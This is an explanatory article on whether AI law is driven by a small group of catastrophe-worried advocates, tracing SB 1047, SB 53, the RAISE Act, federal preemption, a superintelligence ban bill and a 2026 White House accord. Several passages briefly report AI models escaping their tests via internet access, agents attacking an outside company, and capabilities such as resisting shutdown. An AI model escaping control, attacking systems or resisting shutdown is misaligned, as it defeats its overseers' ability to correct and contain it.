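# Should AI law be shaped by the beliefs of a small group of advocates? The argument against it and the replies

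## What does the argument say?

Critics argue that a small group of advocates with extreme beliefs, above all the belief that AI may end humanity, is driving the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), and that lawmakers should rely instead on evidence and broad deliberation. Think tanks, investors and government officials have made this argument since at least 2020, as have some scholars who want tighter control of AI companies.

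### Basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. Catastrophic risk is a broader category that covers harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths, whether or not humanity survives. Fears of existential risk from AI mostly concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. These fears are older than today's chatbots. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* quotes a 2014 warning by the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, who imagined such systems "outsmarting financial markets" and "out-manipulating human leaders". In May 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

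Critics usually attach this fear to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and calculation. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) lists malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare among its early causes. AI safety became a major focus later, particularly among "longtermists", who give top priority to protecting future generations. The movement's donors now fund much of the work on AI risk. However, an effective altruist may care only about malaria, and people can worry about AI without belonging to the movement. Dario Amodei, who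 leads the AI company Anthropic with Daniela Amodei, has warned loudly about the dangers of AI, but Scribner notes that neither of them has identified as an effective altruist.

Much of the dispute is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, built by companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The lightest rules for them require disclosure. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, suggest that companies share information on training data, internal test results and risk management, and that government keep a public record of incidents in which AI causes harm. They also want independent auditors to test AI systems and developers of unreasonably risky systems to pay for the damage those systems cause. Licensing goes further by requiring a company to get official permission before it builds or releases a model.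 Limits on the computing power used in training, a temporary pause in development, and an outright ban go further still.

A government can also choose not to pass a new AI statute. Lind (2026) argues in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* that existing laws, with modifications, can deal with any threat from AI. Lind's reason is that AI is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce or defence, and has no single nature for a comprehensive law to address.

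### Four premises and a conclusion

Set out in full, the argument has this form:

1. The people who fear an AI catastrophe are few.
2. Their beliefs are extreme, meaning far from common opinion or weakly supported.
3. These people are driving AI law.
4. A small group with extreme beliefs should not drive the law.

Therefore lawmakers should discount what these people say and ask for.

Critics rarely spell out every step of the argument. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, came close in remarks quoted in The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*. He said that a "relatively small number of radicals", funded by "wealthy-yet-terrified donors", had major influence on policymakers and regulators, and concluded that it had become necessary to oppose them.

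Surveys can test whether the group is small, and records of funding, lobbying and drafting can test whether it drives the law. Whether such a group *ought* to drive the law is a question about lawmaking that surveys can't settle. Discounting the group's testimony also doesn't require rejecting a bill the group likes, since a senator may find sufficient reason for the bill elsewhere.

### Who makes the argument

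An early case dates from June 2020, when the European Commission was preparing AI legislation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, published its *Foresight in AI Regulation Open Letter* (2020), addressed to the Commission. The signatories compared AI to the internet, which early policy choices had largely shaped. They applauded the Commission for taking up the subject and cautioned it against calls for weaker regulation. The institute's *FLI June 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported more than 120 signatories, including several leading AI researchers.

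The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, criticized the letter in *EU Policymakers Should Ignore AI Concern Trolls*, which describes the signatories as "AI alarmists" who pose as friends of the technology. ITIF argues that AI is extremely unlikely to become anywhere near intelligent in the foreseeable future, and quotes the AI scientists Gary Marcus and Pedro Domingos in support. It says European product safety and liability law already covers most AI systems, and that mainframe computers didn't need their own law either. It also says governments had plenty of time to act on the internet, and that nobody in 1995 could have known how to regulate social media. ITIF calls the letter's worry about jobs elitist because none of the signatories picks crops for a living, and denies that they speak for all AI scientists.

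Most of these arguments are about AI and law, and whether they are right doesn't depend on who signed the letter. The case against the signatories as a group is weaker. None of the passages that ITIF quoted from the letter mentions extinction; ITIF made that connection itself by describing the institute as focused on existential threats. ITIF also told the Commission that scientific consensus disappears as questions get closer to policy, yet it relied on two scientists for its own judgment of AI's prospects.

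That verdict has held up poorly, and ITIF's tone has changed too. In a statement against a proposed ban on superintelligence, ITIF (2026) wrote that more capable AI could accelerate medical breakthroughs, and that advanced AI "presents real questions that policymakers should continue to take seriously". Two months later its president, Daniel Castro, described the camp that wants heavy restrictions as a possible alliance of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans that would pair Senator Bernie Sanders with Steve Bannon. Castro's case against them, in the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), is economic and does not depend on their being a small group.

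Other free-market critics focus on evidence. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *It's time to bring reason to emotional AI debates* argues that calls to regulate AI lack a rational basis in evidence, and that anyone proposing a rule should first demonstrate a systemic problem. Some investors use harsher language. Arnold and Toner mention a venture capitalist's manifesto that listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy", and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". "Doomer" is a hostile label for people who think AI catastrophe is likely. Officials joined the criticism in September 2026, after several AI leaders had called for slower development. Scribner reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", its under secretary Emil Michael said the push for AI safety came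 from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, and Trump called the whole thing a hoax.

Scholars of present-day AI harms reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argue that the greatest risks come from the people who control the technology. The *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023) objects that talk of extinction lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation while other communities are left out.

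The drone writer Faine Greenwood shares their impatience. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) imagines a world where drone safety money bypassed aeronautical engineers and went to bloggers worried about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people. Greenwood assumes that somebody *should* regulate, through the usual slow and boring process. So someone can accept all the argument's claims about the advocates and still want more AI law, provided that other people write it.

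### What "driven by" can mean

The claim that a group drives AI law may mean that nobody would have proposed the law without the group, that only someone who shares the group's beliefs has a good reason to support it, or that the group decided what the text requires.

Suppose that people who fear extinction thought of a rule requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to a public agency, paid for the research behind it and found a legislator to introduce it. The rule's justification would still not depend on their fear. Arnold and Toner point out that aviation and cybersecurity already have incident tracking, and they recommend it for AI because it would serve people who worry about discrimination or surveillance as well as people who worry about extinction. A legislator who puts the chance of extinction at zero can vote for the rule to learn how often AI systems give dangerous medical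 advice.

Readers can tell whose concerns shaped a rule on "serious incidents" only by checking how its text defines the term. A definition limited to an AI system escaping its developer's control reflects the group's fears, while one that also covers fraud and wrongful denial of benefits reflects other people's concerns as well.

The claims about a law's origin, content and justification have to be checked in different ways. The evidence on origin is who provided the money, wrote the drafts and lobbied, and the evidence on content is how the text changed between drafts. To check the claim about justification, one can set aside the belief in catastrophe and ask whether an adequate reason for the law remains.

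Much of the argument's force comes from a shift between these meanings. Critics mostly produce evidence about origin. Third Way's *An AI Agenda for a New Era*, for example, records that effective altruists have funded or founded think tanks on AI risk. But the principle that a small group with extreme beliefs should not drive the law is most convincing as a principle about justification. A law is bad if it makes sense only to people with an unsupported belief, but it is fairly ordinary for a few determined people to think of a law first and for others to accept it for their own reasons. The argument works only if "driving" means the same thing in the factual premise and in the principle, and evidence of where the money came from is not enough to show that it does.

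### What "extreme" can mean

A belief may be extreme because few people hold it or because little supports it. Most odd ideas are wrong, so these often go together, but not always. Arnold and Toner recall that for decades only a handful of bloggers, academics and autodidacts took killer AI seriously, but that by 2024 the fear had reached boardrooms and the senior ranks of the federal government. The belief became much less unusual over those years, but whether it also became better founded depends on the evidence for it, not on how many people hold it.

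The AI researcher Andrew Ng clearly means "unfounded". In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he writes that warnings of an AI takeover rest "less on science than science fiction", a charge that can be investigated. Michael's word "dystopian" is less clear, because a prediction can be both horrible and correct.

Beliefs about AI also need to be separated from the measures their holders support. Eliezer Yudkowsky is extreme in both. He expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, and Third Way reports that he supports shutting down the data centers that train AI, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and has suggested airstrikes on rogue sites. Cases like his make it easy to infer the measures from the belief, as LeCun did in a numbered list called "The Doomer's Delusion", which Muffett preserved in *It’s nice to see Ciaran Martin RTing Yann LeCun on AI Doomerism*. The list starts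 with the belief that AI is likely to kill us all and proceeds, through a series of "hence" steps, to control by a few companies, remote kill switches and a ban on open source AI (models that anyone may download and modify).

The inference marked by "hence" is too strong. A person can think extinction quite likely and ask only for incident reports, perhaps because nothing stronger would pass or because no government could enforce a ban. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026), a member of the AI safety field, reviewed the bills then before Congress and found most of them more modest than a pause, with one much more ambitious. Ordinary beliefs can also lead to drastic measures. The Center for Data Innovation expects a left-right populist coalition to seek moratoriums on data center construction and pauses in AI development, among other measures, because of worries about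 jobs, children, the environment and corporate power. So an objection to airstrikes is not an objection to an audit requirement, even if the same person favours both.

### The reply

The main reply is that lawmakers should judge a warning by the evidence and reasoning behind it, regardless of how many people give it or who pays them. Fortune (2025) quotes Adelstein, a critic of Sacks, who argues that pointing to wealthy donors misses the point because the risks are serious. Others also dispute the argument's factual claims. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) maintains that AI experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside.

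If warnings about AI should be judged on their merits, rich donors do not refute them, but the sincerity of the people who issue them does not establish them either. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, the political communication scholar David Karpf (2026) grants that the insiders who sound the alarm believe what they say, but adds that their belief is no reason for the rest of us to believe them.

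ITIF's own analyst Hodan Omaar gave one of the more careful versions of the reply in a statement to the US Senate. Omaar recalled the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a dangerous black hole. It did not, and halting physics research over that fear would have been misguided. Omaar still concluded that policymakers have to contend with the possible risks of AI, because experts disagree and policymakers cannot know which of them are right about the future.

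This also raises a difficulty for the reply, because most legislators cannot follow the technical dispute well enough to judge a warning on its merits. They have to rely partly on how many qualified people agree, how independent those people are of one another, and what they stand to gain. The size and character of the group are therefore relevant as evidence of whether the warning is true, though better evidence can outweigh them.

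## Which AI laws has the argument been used against?

The argument's best-known target is California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco carried through the legislature in 2024. Critics have since used the argument, or similar ones, against a California disclosure law, a proposed federal ban on superintelligence, and the heads of AI companies who asked for a slowdown.

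### SB 1047

The bill covered very few models. Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, reports a threshold of $100 million in training costs and more computing power than any known model had used. The developer of such a model had to give "reasonable assurance" that it would not cause catastrophic harm, defined as a mass-casualty event or at least $500 million in damage. The developer also had to be able to shut the model down in an emergency, and the bill called for yearly outside audits. Late amendments softened "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" and removed a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, but kept a Board of Frontier Models. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*, called the bill mild and thought that people could presumably already sue a company whose carelessness led to a catastrophe.

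Opponents described SB 1047 very differently. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, says in *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* that the legislature is acting on "science fiction fantasies", and compares the bill to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*. The libertarian magazine Reason titled its article *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. The newsletter From the New World called the bill "a microcosm of Doomer influence". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House, wrote that it seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks".

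Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* makes the plainest claim about numbers. It calls the bill's supporters "a small part of the AI world" and says that almost every other relevant party outside effective altruism had opposed the bill for months. The claim has some support, since the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risk, co-sponsored the bill, and hundreds of academic researchers called it unworkable. But the state Senate had passed it almost unopposed, and Lovely cites several statewide polls in its favour. Two of the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI endorsed it, while the third, LeCun, fought it. Another co-sponsor, Encode Justice, was a youth movement. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that backed the bill, traces the bill's plan for a public computing cluster to Economic Security Project Action, a progressive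 non-profit with no particular interest in extinction risk, and lists Elon Musk among the endorsers. The supporters may well have been a minority of AI specialists, but they were not confined to effective altruism.

Pirate Wires also argued against the bill by citing other proposals from its supporters. Some had suggested strict rules for any model trained with more than 10^23 arithmetic operations, or making it a felony to release fairly small open models. SB 1047 did neither. Someone who distrusts the sponsors might reasonably expect them to seek stricter rules, but that is a prediction about later bills, which legislators can vote against.

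Most of the practical objections were unrelated to beliefs about extinction. According to Fortune (2024), critics objected that the bill's language was vague, that it regulated models rather than their uses, that developers might be held responsible for what customers did with a modified model, and that the burden would strengthen a few rich companies while China caught up. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, warned that the bill would cripple academic research, which depends on open models. Lovely points out that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which led the opposition, had recently backed Li's start-up. That investment is a reason to read her warning carefully, but not to dismiss it.

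Supporters had answers to some of these objections. The $100 million threshold exempted small start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz said developers would have to certify that their models could not cause harm, but under the bill, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty". Wiener amended the shutdown rule to make clear that it did not cover open models. He and two of the co-sponsors answered the charge about existential risk by saying that they had catastrophes in mind, a much lower bar than extinction. The bill's definition of harm supports this, since an attack on a power grid could easily cause $500 million in damage.

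The companies' behaviour also counts against the claim that a fearful few were in control. Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI said such risks were a matter for the federal government. Anthropic, the company most identified with fears about AI, spent part of the summer asking for a weaker bill and offered support only if Wiener made extensive changes. It wanted developers to write their own safety plans and to share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. It later judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, a co-sponsor, made the complaint about small groups against the people then deciding how safe AI should be, who she said could "fit in a minivan".

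Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their cost and computing power, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system worked in a risky setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve.

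In his veto message, Newsom used the argument's demand for evidence but not its criticism of the advocates. He called the bill well-intentioned and did not mention extremists, effective altruists or a minority. His complaint about smaller models is, if anything, a reason for a broader law. But a veto message is a public justification, and a governor under pressure from the state's largest industry may have had reasons that he did not write down. Newsom did write that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

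### Disclosure laws in California and New York

A year later, after an expert panel he had convened issued its report, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Both laws mainly set out what companies must tell the public and the state.

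| | SB 1047 (final text) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe; be able to shut the model down; undergo yearly outside audits | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; protect whistleblowers | Publish safety protocols |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
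| Highest fine | A share of the cost of the computing power used in training | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Outcome | Veto, September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

SB 53 still selects models by computing power, covering those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom had centred his veto of SB 1047 on this kind of computing threshold, but he accepted one a year later. The main change was that SB 53 requires developers to publish what they are doing about the risk of catastrophe, rather than making them responsible for preventing it, as SB 1047 would have done.

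The critics are right that the concerns of people who worry about catastrophe shaped the definitions in SB 53. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers help with biological or nuclear weapons, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developer's control. It does not cover a model that wrongly denies thousands of people their benefits. However, a police chief with no connection to effective altruism would also care about each of the risks it covers.

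Critics attacked SB 53 even though it was mild. In October 2025, two weeks after it was signed, David Sacks accused Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill, of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is the bending of regulation to serve an organised interest, usually the regulated industry. Sacks said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Critics of SB 1047 had described its supporters as sincere people with strange beliefs, whereas Sacks was accusing a large company of using other people's fear for profit. Both accusations may be true of different people, but a critic who makes both needs separate evidence for each.

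In New York the fight was more about campaign money. AI investors funded opposition to Alex Bores, the Act's sponsor in the Assembly. Hochul's amendments gave industry much of what it wanted. They cut the fines and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

### Federal preemption

Opponents of state AI laws have also tried to block them all at once through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by a vote of 99 to 1. Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language in November. That attempt also failed, and in December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice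 Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states that kept burdensome ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect on schedule.

A moratorium on this scale would block far more than the rules that the small group of advocates has asked for. It would stop rules on deepfakes and hiring software as well as rules on frontier models. Its supporters mostly object to the cost of complying with fifty sets of rules, an argument that would be just as strong if nobody had ever predicted an AI catastrophe. In a post quoted by CGTN (2026), Sacks combined the cost argument with a political one, calling "unnecessary regulation" the biggest threat to American innovation and complaining of hurdles set up by state legislatures and "woke" politicians in Washington.

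In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state AI laws for three years. In exchange, it would write existing federal programs into law, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would also order audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. California's SB 53, which Sacks had attacked as a product of fear-mongering, requires no outside audits, so the bipartisan draft went further on this point.

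House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Labour unions and consumer advocates also objected to it, so some opponents of preemption were mainly worried about wages and consumer protection. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, members of both parties took the audits and transparency reports out of the draft and introduced them as a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

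By early December 2026, Congress had neither preempted state AI laws nor set a federal standard for frontier models. Anthropic's draft bill, which would override some state laws, had only added to the dispute. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard has become possible.

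### September 2026

The dispute became national news on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who trained new models at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. Ramkumar (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits Over ‘Out-of-Control’ AI Fears*, reports that Coxon had left OpenAI for Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He found Anthropic's efforts earnest, but concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms humans across a range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down. He said competition made compromises on safety inevitable. He also feared systems that improve themselves, and thought "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people saw his posts.

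Evan Hubinger, a senior employee at Anthropic, backed Coxon. In a post quoted in R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, or making sure it does what people intend. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) recounts, in order, the news that followed within days. Anthropic said it had halted several efforts by scientists whose research could have led to biological weapons. *The Wall Street Journal* reported a second attack by OpenAI's agents on an outside company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put off selling shares to the public that year because of "everything happening with safety".

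On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay that said "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. He asked for more openness inside AI companies, cooperation among democratic governments, and an attempt to bring in authoritarian ones. He also suggested that the largest companies should be free to coordinate a slowdown. Wimbish and Dayen, who write from the left, called the public mood a "mass panic" and suspected that the companies wanted a slowdown because they were burning through their investors' money. They thought a coordinated slowdown looked like a cartel. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, accepted the need for regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write it.

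President Trump replied two days later that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China. Later he said that robots would not be taking over and that the whole thing was a hoax, though "we have to be a little careful". His claim of a conspiracy is the most extreme form of the small-group argument from anyone in high office. He offered no evidence for it, and Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei had all published their views under their own names that week, which suggests there was no conspiracy.

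*Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) collects more specific doubts from Republicans in Congress. Troy Downing of Montana, a former research scientist, saw "a false sense of urgency". Downing asked why executives who could stop the work "in their own shops" wanted government to do it, and concluded that "there's something else going on". Brad Knott of North Carolina distrusted big businesses that "leverage big government to suppress competition". Ralph Norman of South Carolina thought the subject too complex for Congress to act on before the end of the year. Jimmy Patronis of Florida wanted a kill switch for AI but doubted that Congress had the expertise to write the rules.

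Coxon had already given one answer to Downing: a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, so an executive may sincerely want a rule for everyone and keep working until there is one. But a company can take some precautions without anyone else's consent, and one that asks for regulation while skipping those deserves Downing's suspicion. On 28 September OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, which is roughly what Downing had said the executives were free to do.

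Knott's worry fits some rules better than others. A slowdown agreed among the largest companies, or a licence that takes years to obtain, could well protect those companies from newcomers. It is harder to see how a disclosure law would suppress small competitors when its heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue.

Both men complained that the people giving the warning were too powerful, not that the companies were a tiny sect. This was almost the opposite of what Pirate Wires had said about the supporters of SB 1047. By September 2026 the chief executives of two leading AI companies were asking for a slowdown, so critics could no longer easily call the fear of catastrophe marginal. They began to criticize the believers' motives instead of their small number.

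Obernolte, who chairs the House task force on AI, disagreed with his colleagues about timing. "The sooner we can act, the better," he told reporters, pointing to recent "warning shots" and the danger of a "Chernobyl moment". He thought Trump had attacked excessive regulation but had not ruled out all oversight. In the same week Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, promoted a bill on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, write standards that let an organisation identify every agent on its network, check where it came from, monitor it and cut it off. Lawler added that the bill "isn't about stopping AI".

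### Relying on existing law

Lind offered an alternative that assumes nothing about anyone's motives. He noted that Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and fought large technology companies there, reached similar conclusions within days of each other. Trump wrote on 19 September that the government would watch for "BAD" and could deal with it through the existing criminal and civil justice system. Khan wrote that law enforcers could already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous or defective products, and that there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books".

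Khan and Trump are further apart than Lind suggests. Khan warned against letting talk of new legal regimes distract from enforcement, but also said that "any new efforts" should proceed alongside it. That position is compatible with SB 53, the RAISE Act and much more. At that point, Trump was promising not to hinder the industry in any way.

The advantage of relying on existing law is that courts and agencies can apply it immediately, and Congress doesn't have to predict what AI will become. Its weakness is that prosecutors and plaintiffs usually act after somebody has been harmed, and usually have to find out first what happened inside the company. Incident reports and whistleblower protections supply that information, so disclosure rules would help Khan's approach work. Liability also deters companies least when the damage would exceed everything they own, as it would in the worst catastrophes.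 None of this matters much to someone who is confident that such catastrophes won't happen.

Opponents of a new AI statute don't agree on what should take its place. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that had signed the letter urging Newsom to veto SB 1047, compared the warnings to the failed prophecy that the world would end in 2012 and argued that companies should regulate themselves. Lind rejects self-regulation as well as a new statute. He writes that, with a couple of exceptions, self-regulation has worked only in industries that could do the public relatively little harm.

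### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Shortly before Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the most drastic proposal yet to come before Congress. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level regulator has rules and a review process in place. The regulator would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that broke the ban or the pause would face a "corporate death penalty", and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar liken to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

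The bill's definition is broader than its title. It would ban even a system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI's president thought Astra might already count as artificial general intelligence. So on a strict reading, the ban might cover products already on sale.

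Axios placed Sanders on the side of the "doomers", but noted that a significant part of the AI community, including its leaders, takes the possibility of an apocalypse seriously. For Sanders, the small group was "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", and the American people and the rest of the world should decide the future instead. Citing the companies' own admissions, he argued that if their leaders say they are losing control of a dangerous technology, it is irresponsible to let them continue.

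The think tanks hardly used the small-group argument against the ban, though it might seem to apply best there. ITIF objected that many of the most dire risks "remain speculative", that the ban rested largely on predictions about what AI might become, and that China would keep building and gain a decisive lead. It wanted safety research and testing to continue alongside development, with more help from Congress.

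The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had answered an earlier letter in which Sanders asked three AI companies for a pause. In *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, Londoño (2026) examined that letter's evidence case by case. Londoño argued that models at Anthropic and Meta had got out of their tests because humans had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. He conceded that the incident at OpenAI was a stronger case, but thought defenders had learned from it about weaknesses they had not known, and that a pause would let attackers catch up. Sanders had also cited viruses that scientists made with AI's help. Londoño replied that these attack drug-resistant bacteria and could become a treatment.

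Londoño's reply on the viruses is only partly convincing, because the ability to design a useful virus may also help someone design a harmful one. His reading of the Anthropic and Meta cases is fair, but a company can still lose control of a model because the testers made a mistake. Londoño himself wrote that people should take the potential for loss of control seriously.

The R Street Institute judged in September that the bill was unlikely to advance, and by early December Congress had not passed it.

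### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's xAI, signed a voluntary accord. Its main commitments are "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board to study the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the accord to mean that the United States would stay with self-regulation.

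Some of the companies were already doing part of this or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, said only liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks.

On 3 December the six companies agreed to a set of dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will also aim to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work,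 and missing any of the dates would not break the law.

The controls are a precaution against losing control of AI, which is striking given what officials had said in September. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they are meant to monitor the alignment of models and "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Emil Michael, who had called the push for AI safety the product of a dystopian ideology, attended the meeting as a vice chair of the task force that arranged the dates. The task force is called the Super Intelligence Force, though the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI.

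SB 1047, which its opponents called science fiction, would have required outside audits. The White House has now asked for such audits, but without the bill's fines. This suggests that the dispute over beliefs was less about which precautions are sensible than about whether the state may compel them. The opponents have done fairly well at resisting compulsion, but it is hard to tell how much of that success they owe to the argument about a small group. The same coalition also lobbied, threatened to leave California and raised practical objections, some of them good. Newsom did not give the argument as a reason for his veto, and both state disclosure laws passed despite it.

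Critics also pressed the argument harder against SB 1047 and SB 53 than ITIF and Cato did against a ban with prison terms. This may be because a duty to publish a safety plan is harder to object to than a ban, so critics found it easier to attack the people who asked for it.

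## Are fears of AI catastrophe confined to a small group?

Critics who say that few people fear an AI catastrophe tend to conflate three beliefs: that AI needs more regulation than it has, that it carries some risk of catastrophe, and, most radically, that catastrophe is likely enough to justify a ban. A union that worries about hiring software may hold the first belief without considering extinction. Representative Obernolte, who warned of a "Chernobyl moment" and drafted a bill that includes audits, seems to hold the second but not the third.

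Critics who call the group small also have different populations in mind. LeCun's "relatively small number of radicals" could mean a small share of the whole population, while the claim in Pirate Wires was only about the AI world. A belief might be common among voters and rare among specialists, or the reverse.

### Support for more regulation

In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator is a progressive polling project, but it found majorities for more regulation among Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) as well as Democrats (74%).

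This majority existed before the alarming news of September. Navigator found 60% in December 2025. In March 2026, 74% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025.

Many people who aren't pessimistic about AI still want it regulated. In a Navigator Research poll, 57% of people who said they love the technology wanted more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 83% of respondents who expected AI to have a very negative impact said the government had done too little, as did 57% of those who expected equal good and bad and 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. That last group was small, and it was the only one in which a majority thought the current level of regulation was about right.

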